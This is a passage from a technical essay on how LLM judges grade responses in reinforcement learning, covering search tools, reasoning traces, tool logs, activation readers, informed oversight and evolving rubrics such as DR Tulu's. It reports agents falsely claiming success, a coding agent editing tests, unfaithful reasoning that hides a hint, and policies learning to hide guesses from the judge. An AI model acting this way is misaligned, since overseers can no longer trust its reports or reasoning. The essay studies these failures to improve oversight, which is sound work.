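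R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool

R_EM is 1 if the judge picks the right answer and 0 otherwise. R_tool, weighted by λ = 0.5, is a bonus for choosing a suitable search tool, and the sign term cancels it when the verdict is wrong. Without the bonus, the judge stopped searching and its accuracy fell. When the judge could get the bonus even with a wrong verdict, it searched far too much.

The main test used 2,000 new pairs on encyclopedic, scientific and medical questions. The table gives average accuracy across the three subjects. RM-R1 is a judge trained to reason before giving a verdict. FacTool, a fact-checking toolkit, ran the searches for the general models.

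| Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| RM-R1, 7B, trained on OpenRM's data | 68.0% | not tested |
| OpenRM, 7B | not tested | 91.3% |

Giving a general model a search tool added between 1.7 and 8.7 points, so the 91.3% can't come from access to search alone. It is hard to tell how much of it comes from search at all, because Hu and colleagues built the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs, and OpenRM could have learned to recognize answers written without a document. In one pair printed in the paper, an answer opens with a disclaimer that the provided information doesn't discuss the topic and that the answer will rely on the model's own knowledge, which a judge could spot without searching.

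RM-R1, trained on the same data, reached only 68.0% without searching, which suggests that such giveaways don't fully explain OpenRM's higher score. This is the paper's closest comparison between a judge that reasons and one that searches, but the two were also trained differently, so the 23-point gap can't be attributed to search alone. Running the trained OpenRM with its search results blanked out would be a better test of what search adds.

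The labels are questionable too. DeepSeek-V3.1 without search agreed with them on only 33% of the medical pairs, much worse than guessing. The model may have preferred confident but unsupported writing, or the answer written from the document may often not have been the one a careful reader would choose. Without human labels, it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

OpenRM's advantage nearly disappeared on ordinary preference tests. It scored 79.4% on PandaLM, which tests instruction following, and 77.7% on RewardBench. The 7-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, which doesn't search, scored 77.7% and 78.5%, although it was trained on 420,000 examples and OpenRM on 27,000.

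Hu and colleagues also used OpenRM to choose preference pairs for training other models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on those pairs averaged 48.0% on three question-answering tests, compared with 47.1% when RM-R1 chose the pairs and 45.9% before training. On TriviaQA, the test closest to pure factual recall, training on OpenRM's pairs did not change the score, while training on RM-R1's raised it by about a point.

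### Uneven gains on common benchmarks

You et al. compared five agentic judges with three reasoning judges that had no tools, using the same benchmarks, and ran some of the missing tests themselves. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors despite differences in style.

| Judge | What it does before deciding | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | reasons and runs code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
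| Agentic Reward Model | adds correctness checks to a preference score | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | has verifiers check separate aspects | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | picks a tool to suit the problem | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | calls outside tools | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | reasons only | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RM-R1 | reasons only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
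| RRM | reasons only | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |

Only TIR-Judge clearly beats the reasoning judges on RM-Bench, and no agentic judge clearly beats them on JudgeBench. TIR-Judge learned to use its tool through reinforcement learning, whereas Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent ran on the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. This fits the OpenReward results, in which untrained models gained little from a search tool. However, the judges are built on different models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

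It also says very little about web search, since it leaves out both OpenRM and SAGE. The benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of responses, and a judge can often settle those by reading them carefully. The scores by subject give a better idea of what a tool is good for. TIR-Judge scored 91.9 on RM-Bench's mathematics, where the best reasoning judge scored 83.9. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions it scored 60.8, below all three reasoning judges, and running code is indeed an odd way to find out a missing fact. (It also trailed the best reasoning judge by 11 points on JudgeBench's mathematics, so even this pattern isn't consistent.)

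Searching for evidence looks more useful when the verdict depends on something outside the response. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 100 episodes in which an agent worked as a personal assistant. People had labelled whether the agent met each of 2,586 criteria. An agent may report that it has done something when it hasn't, so the paper's judge, Sauron, inspects the environment and the agent's record, and accepts a claim only after checking it against the source. Sauron had the highest F1 of five verifiers with each of the eight underlying models tested, and it cost less than the strongest competitor.

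### Search against a larger reasoning budget

There also seems to be no direct comparison between search and a larger reasoning budget, but some experiments from 2026 measure parts of the difference.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) varied the compute while holding the evidence fixed. For each of 300 real-world claims, the judge could not search and instead read evidence collected by fact-checkers, mixed with passages written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, and a vote over five of its verdicts was right on 196. A procedure in which models proposed findings and another model audited them was right on 195 when its conclusions overrode the judge's. A 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family was right on only 156, mainly because it declined to decide much more often.

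The extra compute improved the best single judge's score by about three percentage points. The experiment can't show what a search would have added, because the judge already had the relevant evidence. It does show that finding the right page doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Even with the fact-checkers' own evidence, the vote was wrong on more than a third of the claims, with four possible verdicts for each.

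Some of a searching judge's advantage may also come from splitting the response into claims, which doesn't require search. In the clinical-note tests in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a judge with a plain prompt and a reasoning budget scored 0.670, while a pipeline that made a separate call for each fact scored 0.786. A fair test of search would therefore also let the judge without search check the response claim by claim.

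The case for search is probably strongest on plain factual questions, where reasoning changed few verdicts in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

### When the retrieved evidence fails

Search can make a judge less accurate. *CaseFacts* (2026) tested a language model on claims about US Supreme Court decisions, and its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 57.4% when it could search the open web. The searches sometimes returned cases only loosely related to the claim. The drop is small, but a judge also did worse when Kumar and colleagues gave it the wrong document. Badshah and colleagues found that retrieval made their judges less certain in 14–29% of cases. Their system withholds a verdict when uncertainty is too high.

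A relevant but false page is more dangerous, because it makes the judge more certain. Suppose the policy got 1911 from a careless tourism page, and the judge's search returns the same page. The judge will find clear support for the wrong date. Three travel sites that agree don't help if they all copied that page, as with rollouts that share a source. A judge can reduce this risk by looking for a source with first-hand knowledge of the date, such as the library or a newspaper of the time. You et al. warn that a verdict can look well supported even when the trail of evidence behind it is flawed.

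Many claims have no web page that settles them. The history of a small-town library, for example, may exist only on paper. Language models handle such claims badly. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in a recent competition on real-world claims, no system scored above 0.1 on claims whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". In their own experiment, when they removed the fact-checkers' evidence and left only the unrelated passages, the judges and the auditing procedure still decided 7–14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, since a model can remember a well-known claim.

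The judge in the BrowseComp experiments counts a condition only if a search confirms it, so an unconfirmed condition lowers the score as much as a false one. As a training reward, this rule would penalize true but obscure details and teach the policy to stick to what is easy to find online. A judge that abstains on unconfirmed conditions avoids a false verdict, but group-based training must then either give the rollout a score anyway or leave it out.

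If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, a judge that searches can also score well by finding the answer key, and its accuracy won't carry over to new questions. Zeng and colleagues describe no filter for pages containing the answers. Such pages probably didn't affect their results much, since a model that could find the answers would be unlikely to have scored only 19% after dozens of searches. The risk is greater for older and more widely copied question sets.

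Finally, search results change as the web does. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches about three months later and compared the top three pages for each question. On a scale where 1 means all three pages matched and 0.5 means two did, the average overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA. The error rates stayed within their limits, and the share of answers judged moved by no more than six points. An individual answer could still get a different verdict, however, and in training the same response might be rewarded one month but not the next. For encyclopedic questions, OpenRM makes its searches repeatable by using a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, but it can't use that copy to check anything that happened later.

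## Showing the judge how the response was produced

A search can confirm that the library opened in 1913, but the judge needs the process trace to tell whether the policy found that date or guessed it.

The difference matters in training. Suppose five of the eight rollouts give 1913 and one of those five is a guess. If the judge scores only the answers, the guess gets the same advantage as the four well-researched answers, +0.375. If the judge also reads the traces and fails the guess, the group's average score drops from 0.625 to 0.5. The guess then gets an advantage of −0.5, and the other four correct answers get +0.5 each.

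### Four kinds of trace

| Kind of trace | What produces it | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | the policy | the policy picked a date because it sounded plausible |
| Tool calls and their outputs | the policy writes the calls, the environment writes the outputs | the policy cites a page it never opened |
| Changes to files or other state | the policy's actions on the environment | a coding agent edited a test instead of fixing the program |
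| Activations | the policy's network as it runs | an internal signal that the answer is probably wrong |

The environment here is whatever software the policy acts on, such as a search engine, a code repository or a calendar.

Mathematical solutions often have no tool log, so the reasoning text may be the only place where a guess is visible. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) looked for guesses in AM-DeepSeek-R1-0528-Distilled, a widely used set of model-written solutions that had passed a check of the final answer only. They estimate that 7.0% of the solutions passed despite faulty reasoning. A model trained on that set also learns from the faulty reasoning.

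A judge can settle simpler questions with a tool log. If a coding agent reports that all tests pass and the log contains no test command, the report is unfounded, however well the agent explains its code. A judge can use the log of commands in the same way in the database example from Kwok and colleagues.

A judge can tell whether an action had its intended effect by checking the state of the environment. An assistant may call a calendar tool, get an error, and still tell the user that the meeting is booked. Sanayei and colleagues built Sauron to catch such cases. A log of the agent's actions is still useful because the final state may not show what happened along the way, for instance if the agent deleted a file and then restored an older copy.

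Activations are the numbers a network computes for each token it reads or writes. People can't interpret them directly, so a judge that uses them has to learn what they mean from labelled examples.

### The informed oversight problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the need for this kind of information as the "informed oversight problem". Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the problem for an agent A that produces an action y and receives a reward B(y) from an overseer B, who wants A to do as well as it can on some goal U. From A's point of view, maximizing the reward is equivalent to maximizing U if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict where the overseer's estimate will be wrong.

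Judging a response without seeing how it was produced can fail even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* repeats Christiano's example of plagiarism. An overseer that wants original work may be unable to tell that a passage is copied, even though the agent knows which book it came from. With a record of the books the agent opened, the overseer would only have to compare the passage with those books.

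A LessWrong entry also called *Informed oversight* describes one attempted solution, which is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action. But the overseer must then understand something about how the agent thinks. Christiano later gave the example of an agent defending a computer system. An overseer could watch every bit that crosses the network and still miss an attack because it doesn't know what the bits mean.

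An overseer could instead mark down anything it doesn't understand. In reply to this suggestion, Christiano argued that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent trained this way could never use them. A judge that fails every answer without visible support has the same drawback on a smaller scale, since a policy may produce the right date from memory.

Language models make it easier to try showing the judge how a response was produced, because they write much of their reasoning in ordinary words. Experiments are needed to find out whether those words are a good enough record of the agent's thinking.

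### Checking each step or weighing the whole trace

A judge can check the steps of a trace one at a time. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, define this formally. For a problem x and a trace with steps τ_1, …, τ_L, the judge h answers YES or NO for each step:

h(x, τ_1, …, τ_ℓ) = YES if step ℓ follows from the problem and the earlier steps

The judge accepts the trace if every answer is YES. Otherwise it reports the first step that gets a NO. Later steps don't matter, because they may depend on the mistake.

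If the library trace uses the grant year as the opening year, a judge that checks each step can reject that step without knowing when the library opened.

A judge makes a soundness error when it accepts a bad step and a completeness error when it rejects a good one. Balcan and colleagues treat soundness errors as worse when a judge guides a policy through a solution, since the policy will build on an accepted mistake but can usually try again after a wrong rejection. But when the judge scores finished traces, wrong rejections add up, and reasoning models often write hundreds of steps. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, independently, it accepts a flawless ten-step solution 82% of the time and a flawless hundred-step one 13% of the time.

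The judge can instead read the whole trace as evidence for one verdict. This suits traces in which the policy corrects its own mistakes. For example, the policy might first settle on 1911, then open the library's history page and correct itself. A strict step checker stops at the wrong inference and rejects the trace, but a judge reading to the end can see that the policy found and fixed the mistake. But a judge that gives only one verdict doesn't have to examine every step, and can easily miss a mistake in the middle of a long trace.

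Wu and colleagues try to get the benefits of both by having another model condense the trace into a short solution, leaving out abandoned attempts and repeated calculations. Their verifier then checks the steps of this summary and reports the first error. On their own test set, it scored an F1 of 83.1, against 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. However, the summarizer could also repair a gap in the original argument, and the verifier could not detect the change.

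Judges that score each step of a response are called process reward models. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish classifiers, which output a number for each step, from generative models, which write a critique and then label the step correct or incorrect. They trained a generative judge, ThinkPRM, on 1,000 critiques containing about 8,000 step labels. On ProcessBench, it scored up to 8 F1 points higher than a classifier built on the same base model and trained on 712,000 labels.

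A judge that has the trace can still gain a lot from its own reasoning if it has been trained to check steps. Without that training, the same base models did badly. Changing a few words of the instructions moved F1 by as much as 3 to 4 points. Some judges ignored the given solution and solved the problem themselves, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

### Correct steps and important steps

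A step can be correct and still contribute nothing. To measure how much a step contributes, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use the idea of advantage for single steps instead of whole rollouts:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that the policy reaches a given final answer when it continues from the text s, and Q(s, a) is the same probability after it adds step a. The researchers estimated both by sampling 50 continuations from each point. They called a step consequential if Q(s, a) very probably differed from V(s) by more than 0.1.

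In one geometry problem, the policy wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The remarks look similar, but the first changed nothing and the second exposed a sign error, raising the chance of a correct final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

Judges were poor at telling consequential steps from the rest. Only 1.8% of steps in the main test were consequential, so Du and colleagues used a measure that combines precision and recall, and compared the judges' scores with a ceiling set by the noise in the estimates. The ceiling was nine times the score of the best judge without special training. Trained critics reached about half the ceiling on responses with wrong answers (0.28 to 0.30, against roughly 0.6), but scored only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with correct answers, where the ceiling was between 0.51 and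 0.64.

The main results come from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode off. They also concern importance, not correctness, so they don't show that judges fail to find errors. But they suggest that a judge assigning credit within a successful rollout may well reward the remark about the setup as much as the one about point A.

### Judges with and without the reasoning text

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) is the most direct test of how reasoning text affects a judge. Ten judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, with and without seeing the reasoning that led to them. The questions came from two factual and two mathematical datasets, 500 from each.

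The table gives results for five of the judges on Natural Questions, with answers by Qwen3-8B. The first figure in each cell is the result without the reasoning, and the second is the result with it. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's error rates.

| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% |
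| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 75% → 85% | 19% → 57% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% |

The reasoning persuaded the weaker judges. Asked to name the woman in a Green Day music video, for example, the policy started from a false premise about the song and argued coherently to the wrong name. Stronger judges could sometimes use the reasoning as evidence against the answer. In another case, the policy answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but noted in its reasoning that some sources might give 1957, the correct year.

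Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can make partial use of reasoning, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Only 23.2% of the answers were right, so a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with the truth 76.8% of the time. Claude agreed with the truth more often when it had the reasoning because it rejected far more answers, both right and wrong. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.74, while DeepSeek's rose slightly from 0.73 to 0.76. On HotpotQA, none of the three strong judges agreed with the truth more often when it had the reasoning.

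The opposite happened on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems where 94% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but this gain is misleading because the model was now accepting 99% of the answers, including most of the wrong ones.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In another experiment on Natural Questions, where Qwen3-8B got more of the questions right, showing the judge the reasoning barely changed Qwen3-8B's agreement as a judge (63.4% and 63.3%) but raised Qwen3-32B's from 54.9% to 62.3%. It isn't clear why the two experiments differ so much.

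The style of the reasoning clearly affects the judges' decisions. When the answers and reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger policy, every judge accepted more answers after reading the reasoning. The researchers also inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same. With the statements at the end, it fell only to 39.2%. A judge might reasonably take such interruptions as a sign of a confused policy, but they provide no information about the facts being checked, such as when Toyota reached America.

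All the judges in this study gave their verdicts without reasoning first. A judge that reasoned through the trace might be less swayed by a fluent argument, and the ThinkPRM results suggest this is true at least in mathematics. The policy also answered the factual questions without tools, so its reasoning contained only what it remembered or made up.

### A study where the traces made little difference

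In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot answers better when it can see its own earlier replies in a conversation. They took 350 real conversations, generated responses with and without those replies in context, and had GPT-5 pick the better response. In the main experiments, GPT-5 read the thinking traces as well as the final responses. As a side check, they also tested the effect of removing the traces.

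When they repeated one of the comparisons with the traces removed, the conclusions stayed broadly the same. Qwen3-4B still did better with its earlier replies in context. Two other models, which had roughly tied on quality, now showed slight differences, one doing better with its earlier replies and the other without them. GPT-5.2 didn't expose its traces, so its results aren't evidence either way.

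This is reassuring for a developer who wants to compare two systems and has no access to their reasoning. It is weaker evidence about training, which depends on individual verdicts, because many verdicts could change and the changes could cancel out in the win rates. The check also can't show which version of the judge was more accurate, since there are no correct answers to compare against.

The judge may also have treated some of the thinking as part of the reply. One of its comments on Qwen3-4B complains of a "long, repetitive internal monologue", which is an odd criticism of a thinking trace, since such traces are often long and repetitive. A developer who shows the judge reasoning text should specify in the instructions whether the judge is to grade it or only use it as evidence.

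Judges have so far benefited most clearly from seeing records of what an agent did, as in the clinical study described earlier. Unlike a chain of reasoning about a remembered date, those records contain facts from outside the policy.

### When the reasoning isn't what produced the answer

Reading the trace helps the judge less if the policy didn't reach its answer the way the trace describes. Du and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in which models followed a hint in the prompt but never mentioned it in their reasoning. They then ran their own version on 100 accounts of personal conflicts, chosen because readers strongly agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The hint suggested that the writer was not in the wrong.

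With the hint, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that took the writer's side rose from 37% to 95%, and the share with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In most cases the hint had settled the answer before the reasoning began, so a judge shown only the reasoning would read an argument for a conclusion the model had already reached.

A model can also reason soundly and then give a different final answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, with thinking on, changed its answers under pressure in 12.0% of cases on one set of questions. In about half of those cases (50.7%, margin of error about 12 points), the reasoning still ended at the correct answer. A judge could catch this with fairly little effort by checking whether the answer matches the conclusion of the trace.

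In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) asked whether a reader can reach the answer from the reasoning alone. They deleted the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning, then had GPT-4o mini predict it from the reasoning twice, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two predictions match. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with several steps missing.

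They also measured whether the policy itself depends on its reasoning. They cut the trace off after k tokens, made the policy answer at once, and compared the probability of its final answer, p_k, with the probability after the full trace of T tokens, p_T:

CIR = (1/T) × the sum of JS(p_k, p_T), for k from 1 to T

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If CIR is close to zero, the policy was about as likely to give its answer before the reasoning as after it.

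Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks, rewarding only correct answers. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks and causal importance on 19. On a matrix task, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no worked steps. Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning gave similar or better accuracy, so the reasoning probably hadn't helped the model answer correctly.

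The results were better on tasks where reasoning mattered. When training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, both measures rose reliably. Du and colleagues cite similar findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. A judge can therefore trust the trace more on hard problems, where developers mostly need help, than on easy ones.

### Why tool logs are harder to falsify

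A policy can write that it checked the library's history page without having opened it. Faking that visit in the tool log is harder, because the environment writes the tool outputs. A judge can therefore treat the log as a record of what happened, as long as the developer keeps it somewhere the policy can't edit.

The policy still chooses which calls to make. It can run only a test that is sure to pass, or a command that just prints a success message, and the log will record either one. So the judge has to check whether a call could have exposed a mistake, as well as whether it took place. A log also shows that the policy opened a page, but not that it interpreted the page correctly or that the page was right. If the policy copied 1911 from the tourism site, the judge can use the log to identify the source of the error only if it can tell that the site is unreliable.

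### Reading the policy's activations

A judge that reads the policy's activations isn't limited to what the policy writes down. Li and Zhu (2026) trained *HSRM*, a small reward model that takes the activations from the end of each reasoning step and produces a score for the whole solution. It learns from the policy's own solutions, labelled only by whether the final answer is right, and is trained to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem.

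The researchers tested HSRM with four sizes of Qwen3 on four sets of mathematics problems, choosing the best of eight solutions each time. In 15 of the 16 combinations, HSRM, with about 2 million parameters, matched or beat a 55-million-parameter model that read the text. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model was better on the harder problems, especially the AIME.

To check that the advantage came from the activations, Li and Zhu used GSM8K to compare small models of similar design that read the text, the activations or both. The text reader chose a correct solution for 82.2% of problems, and the best activation reader for 86.9%. Given one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem, the text reader ranked the correct one higher 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and the activation reader did so 72% of the time. But the text reader had to learn language from scratch,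 so this comparison exaggerates the gap between activations and a competent reader of text. Giving the model both inputs didn't help.

With thinking mode on, activations from the final answer alone were more useful than those from the whole trace. For Qwen3-4B, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 67% to 88% when the thinking was left out of HSRM's input, although the accuracy of the chosen solutions hardly changed (86.3% and 87.0%). Li and Zhu suggest that activations in the middle of the thinking reflect ideas the model later abandons. The final answer's activations still depend on the thinking, since the policy has all of it in context when it writes the answer, so they work somewhat like a summary of the trace.

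Anyone with the text and the policy's weights could compute the activations, but an ordinary judge has different weights, so the activations give it information about the policy that it couldn't have worked out from the response. Using activations requires access to the inside of the policy, which users of commercial models don't have. The method has also had little testing outside mathematics. Li and Zhu kept the policy fixed, but in reinforcement learning the policy's weights change with every update, and a reward model that had learned to read the old activations might misread the new ones.

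### Reward the trace or keep it for inspection

Rewarding a policy based on what its reasoning text contains can make the text less informative about how the policy reached its answer. Suppose a rollout includes the line "I can't find the opening date, so I'll say 1913". A judge that sees this line can fail the guess, which should train the policy to look harder. But it could equally train the policy to leave the line out and keep guessing, and the judge would no longer be able to spot the guesses.

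Rewarding reasoning doesn't have to make it worse; the effect depends on what the reward measures. When Yu and colleagues added their two measures to the reward for correct answers, scores on both measures improved with no loss of accuracy. A short round of training on good example traces beforehand also helped. But their measures test whether the reasoning text leads to the answer and whether the policy uses that text, so a trace could score well on both and still omit something that influenced the policy.

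A developer therefore has to choose whether to use the reasoning in the reward. If it is used, the judge can penalize guesses and bad arguments in every rollout. If it is left out, people or a separate judge can still use it to find out what training is doing, including whether the policy is exploiting the judge. But the reasoning may still get worse, as it often did in the puzzle experiments when only answers were rewarded. Filtering training examples involves a milder form of the same choice. If a developer removes examples whose reasoning looks like guesswork, the policy learns from traces that look sound but may not be.

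For agents that use tools, the developer can avoid much of the conflict by basing the reward on the answer, the tool log and the final state of the environment. In the library case, the log alone shows that the policy guessed, because no page it opened gives 1913. A mathematics problem leaves no such log, so the developer can instead ask for a full written solution as part of the response and have the judge grade that, while leaving the policy's private reasoning out of the reward.

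## Turning comparisons and search results into written criteria

A judge that searches for the library's opening date may have to search again for every response it grades. A developer can avoid this by gathering the information once and storing it in a rubric, which serves as a partial answer key. One search could provide two criteria: the response gives 1913 as the year of opening, and it names Andrew Carnegie as the donor. The judge can then grade any number of responses without searching again or comparing them with each other.

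Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, turn such a rubric into a reward as follows:

S(x, y) = [sum of w_k × J(r_k, y)] / [sum of the positive w_k]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r_k is a criterion and w_k is its weight. The judge's score J is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the response meets the criterion. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights.

### Criteria from memory, from search and from rollouts

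A model that writes a rubric from memory can only include facts it learned in training. If those don't include the year the library opened, it may write that the response should give the year of opening, and a response that gives 1911 will then score the same as one that gives 1913. Shao and colleagues call such criteria descriptive, as opposed to assertive criteria, which specify the content, as in "gives 1913 as the year of opening".

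They measured how often each way of writing a rubric produced assertive criteria, and how accurate those criteria were.

| How the criteria were written | Assertive | Accuracy of assertive criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One general rubric for every prompt | 0% | not applicable |
| From the model's memory | 22% | 0.94 |
| After a search on the question | 56% | 0.97 |
| From the policy's current responses and searches | 52% | 1.00 |

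A version of GPT-4o with web search made these assessments. It was told not to mark down claims it couldn't verify, so the accuracy figures may be too high.

Differences between current rollouts can also show which mistakes the policy is making after a thousand updates, so the criteria can address them. A search before training can establish what a good response should contain, but it can't predict those mistakes. If the rollouts include searches, they may also contain pages that the initial search missed.

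### How DR Tulu writes and revises a rubric

DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and research papers and writes long answers with citations. Its training method, reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics, works like this:

1. Before training, the system searches with the original question and gives the results to a language model, which writes the initial rubric. These criteria stay in use throughout training. (About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 training questions came with rubrics, which replaced this step.)
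2. At each training step, the policy makes eight attempts at the question, with up to ten tool calls in each.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the question, the existing criteria and all eight attempts, including what their searches returned. It writes up to five new criteria, or none if the existing ones are sufficient. Positive criteria reward a strength or a newly found fact. Negative criteria penalize a fault, such as copying retrieved text word for word to get a better citation score.
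4. GPT-4.1-mini scores every attempt on every criterion, old and new. The training algorithm updates the policy using these scores, along with separate rewards for format, searching and citations.
5. For each criterion added during training, the system computes the standard deviation of the eight scores. It deletes any criterion with a standard deviation of zero, and keeps at most the five with the largest.

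Step 3 uses other responses, search results and the record of how each response was produced. The judge in step 4 has only the question, one response and one criterion.

The rule in step 5 measures how well a criterion separates the attempts, not whether it is right. A criterion that splits them four against four has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that catches a serious error in a single attempt has 0.33. A criterion about a trivial difference in style could therefore replace a check for a rare but dangerous mistake. *SERPO* (2026) instead keeps an archive of stronger and weaker answers to each prompt and favors criteria that score the stronger ones higher. A criterion that scores the weaker ones higher becomes a candidate for removal, however widely it spreads the scores. This only works if the system can tell which answers are stronger.

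### When a criterion stops working

Suppose a user asks for a short history of the Carnegie library. The initial rubric covers the opening date and the donor, and an early training step adds a criterion about the library's role in the town.

| Training step | Criterion | Attempts that meet it | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Discusses the library's role in the town | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | kept |
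| 600 | Discusses the library's role in the town | 8 of 8 | 0 | dropped |
| 600 | Describes a documented use of the building, such as its use as a hospital in the 1918 influenza epidemic | 2 of 8 | 0.43 | added |

At step 100, four attempts describe evening classes and a children's room, and the other four give only dates. By step 600, the policy has learned to end every history with a sentence about the library being at the heart of the community. The judge accepts this because the criterion doesn't require any facts. All eight attempts also give the right date and donor, so they all score 1 and every advantage is zero.

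However, two of the attempts found a newspaper article about the hospital. GPT-4.1 identifies this difference and writes the new criterion. Once it replaces the old one, two attempts in a similar group would score 1 and the other six would score 0.67. Their advantages would be +0.25 and −0.08, so training would again encourage the policy to look for facts.

*MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for points that a response earns without supplying the content a criterion is meant to reward. It caps points based on how much of the requirement the response covers and supports. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer separate the responses, then rescores the same responses before updating the policy.

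Shao and colleagues observed a real case in a small experiment where they trained a model on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. The only initial criterion was that the response should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some attempts contained Python code instead of a survey. With evolving rubrics, new negative criteria penalized the code, and it became less common. Because the initial criterion was deliberately minimal, the experiment illustrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how large the benefit would be in ordinary training.

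### What search and revision added

To test whether the source of the initial rubric matters, Shao and colleagues trained the same model for 500 steps with each of three kinds of fixed rubric. They evaluated the results on SQAv2 (questions about scientific literature), HealthBench (criteria written by doctors), ResearchQA (research questions in many fields) and DeepResearchBench (long reports).

| Rubric | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
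|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| From memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| From search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The search-based rubric had the best average, but almost all the improvement from training was on SQAv2, where the rubric written from memory did slightly better. The training questions for this experiment were all scientific, like those in SQAv2. On the other three benchmarks, the search-based rubric mostly prevented the losses that the other rubrics caused.

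In a longer experiment of 2,500 steps, removing the evolving criteria lowered average performance by up to two points, and the gap widened as training continued. This fits the idea that fixed criteria become less useful as the policy improves, but two points is a modest gain for rewriting the rubric at every step.

The full training run took 4,000 steps and raised the average score across four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. In the same comparison, OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9 and Tongyi DeepResearch, the best earlier open model, scored 50.0. The evolving criteria alone can't account for most of the 11.7-point gain, since training with a fixed search-based rubric also helped.

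The method also doesn't need a judge much stronger than the policy. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu was trained from, both wrote and applied the criteria, 1,000 steps of training added 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the GPT models. Qwen3-8B read only the final answers when writing criteria because the full traces didn't fit in its context, which may explain part of the gap.

Shao and colleagues argue that privileged information can improve a judge "far beyond what infinite reasoning tokens alone can achieve". Their results support adding information, but they didn't test this comparison by instead giving a larger reasoning budget to the judge or to the model writing rubrics from memory.

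### Doing the research before training

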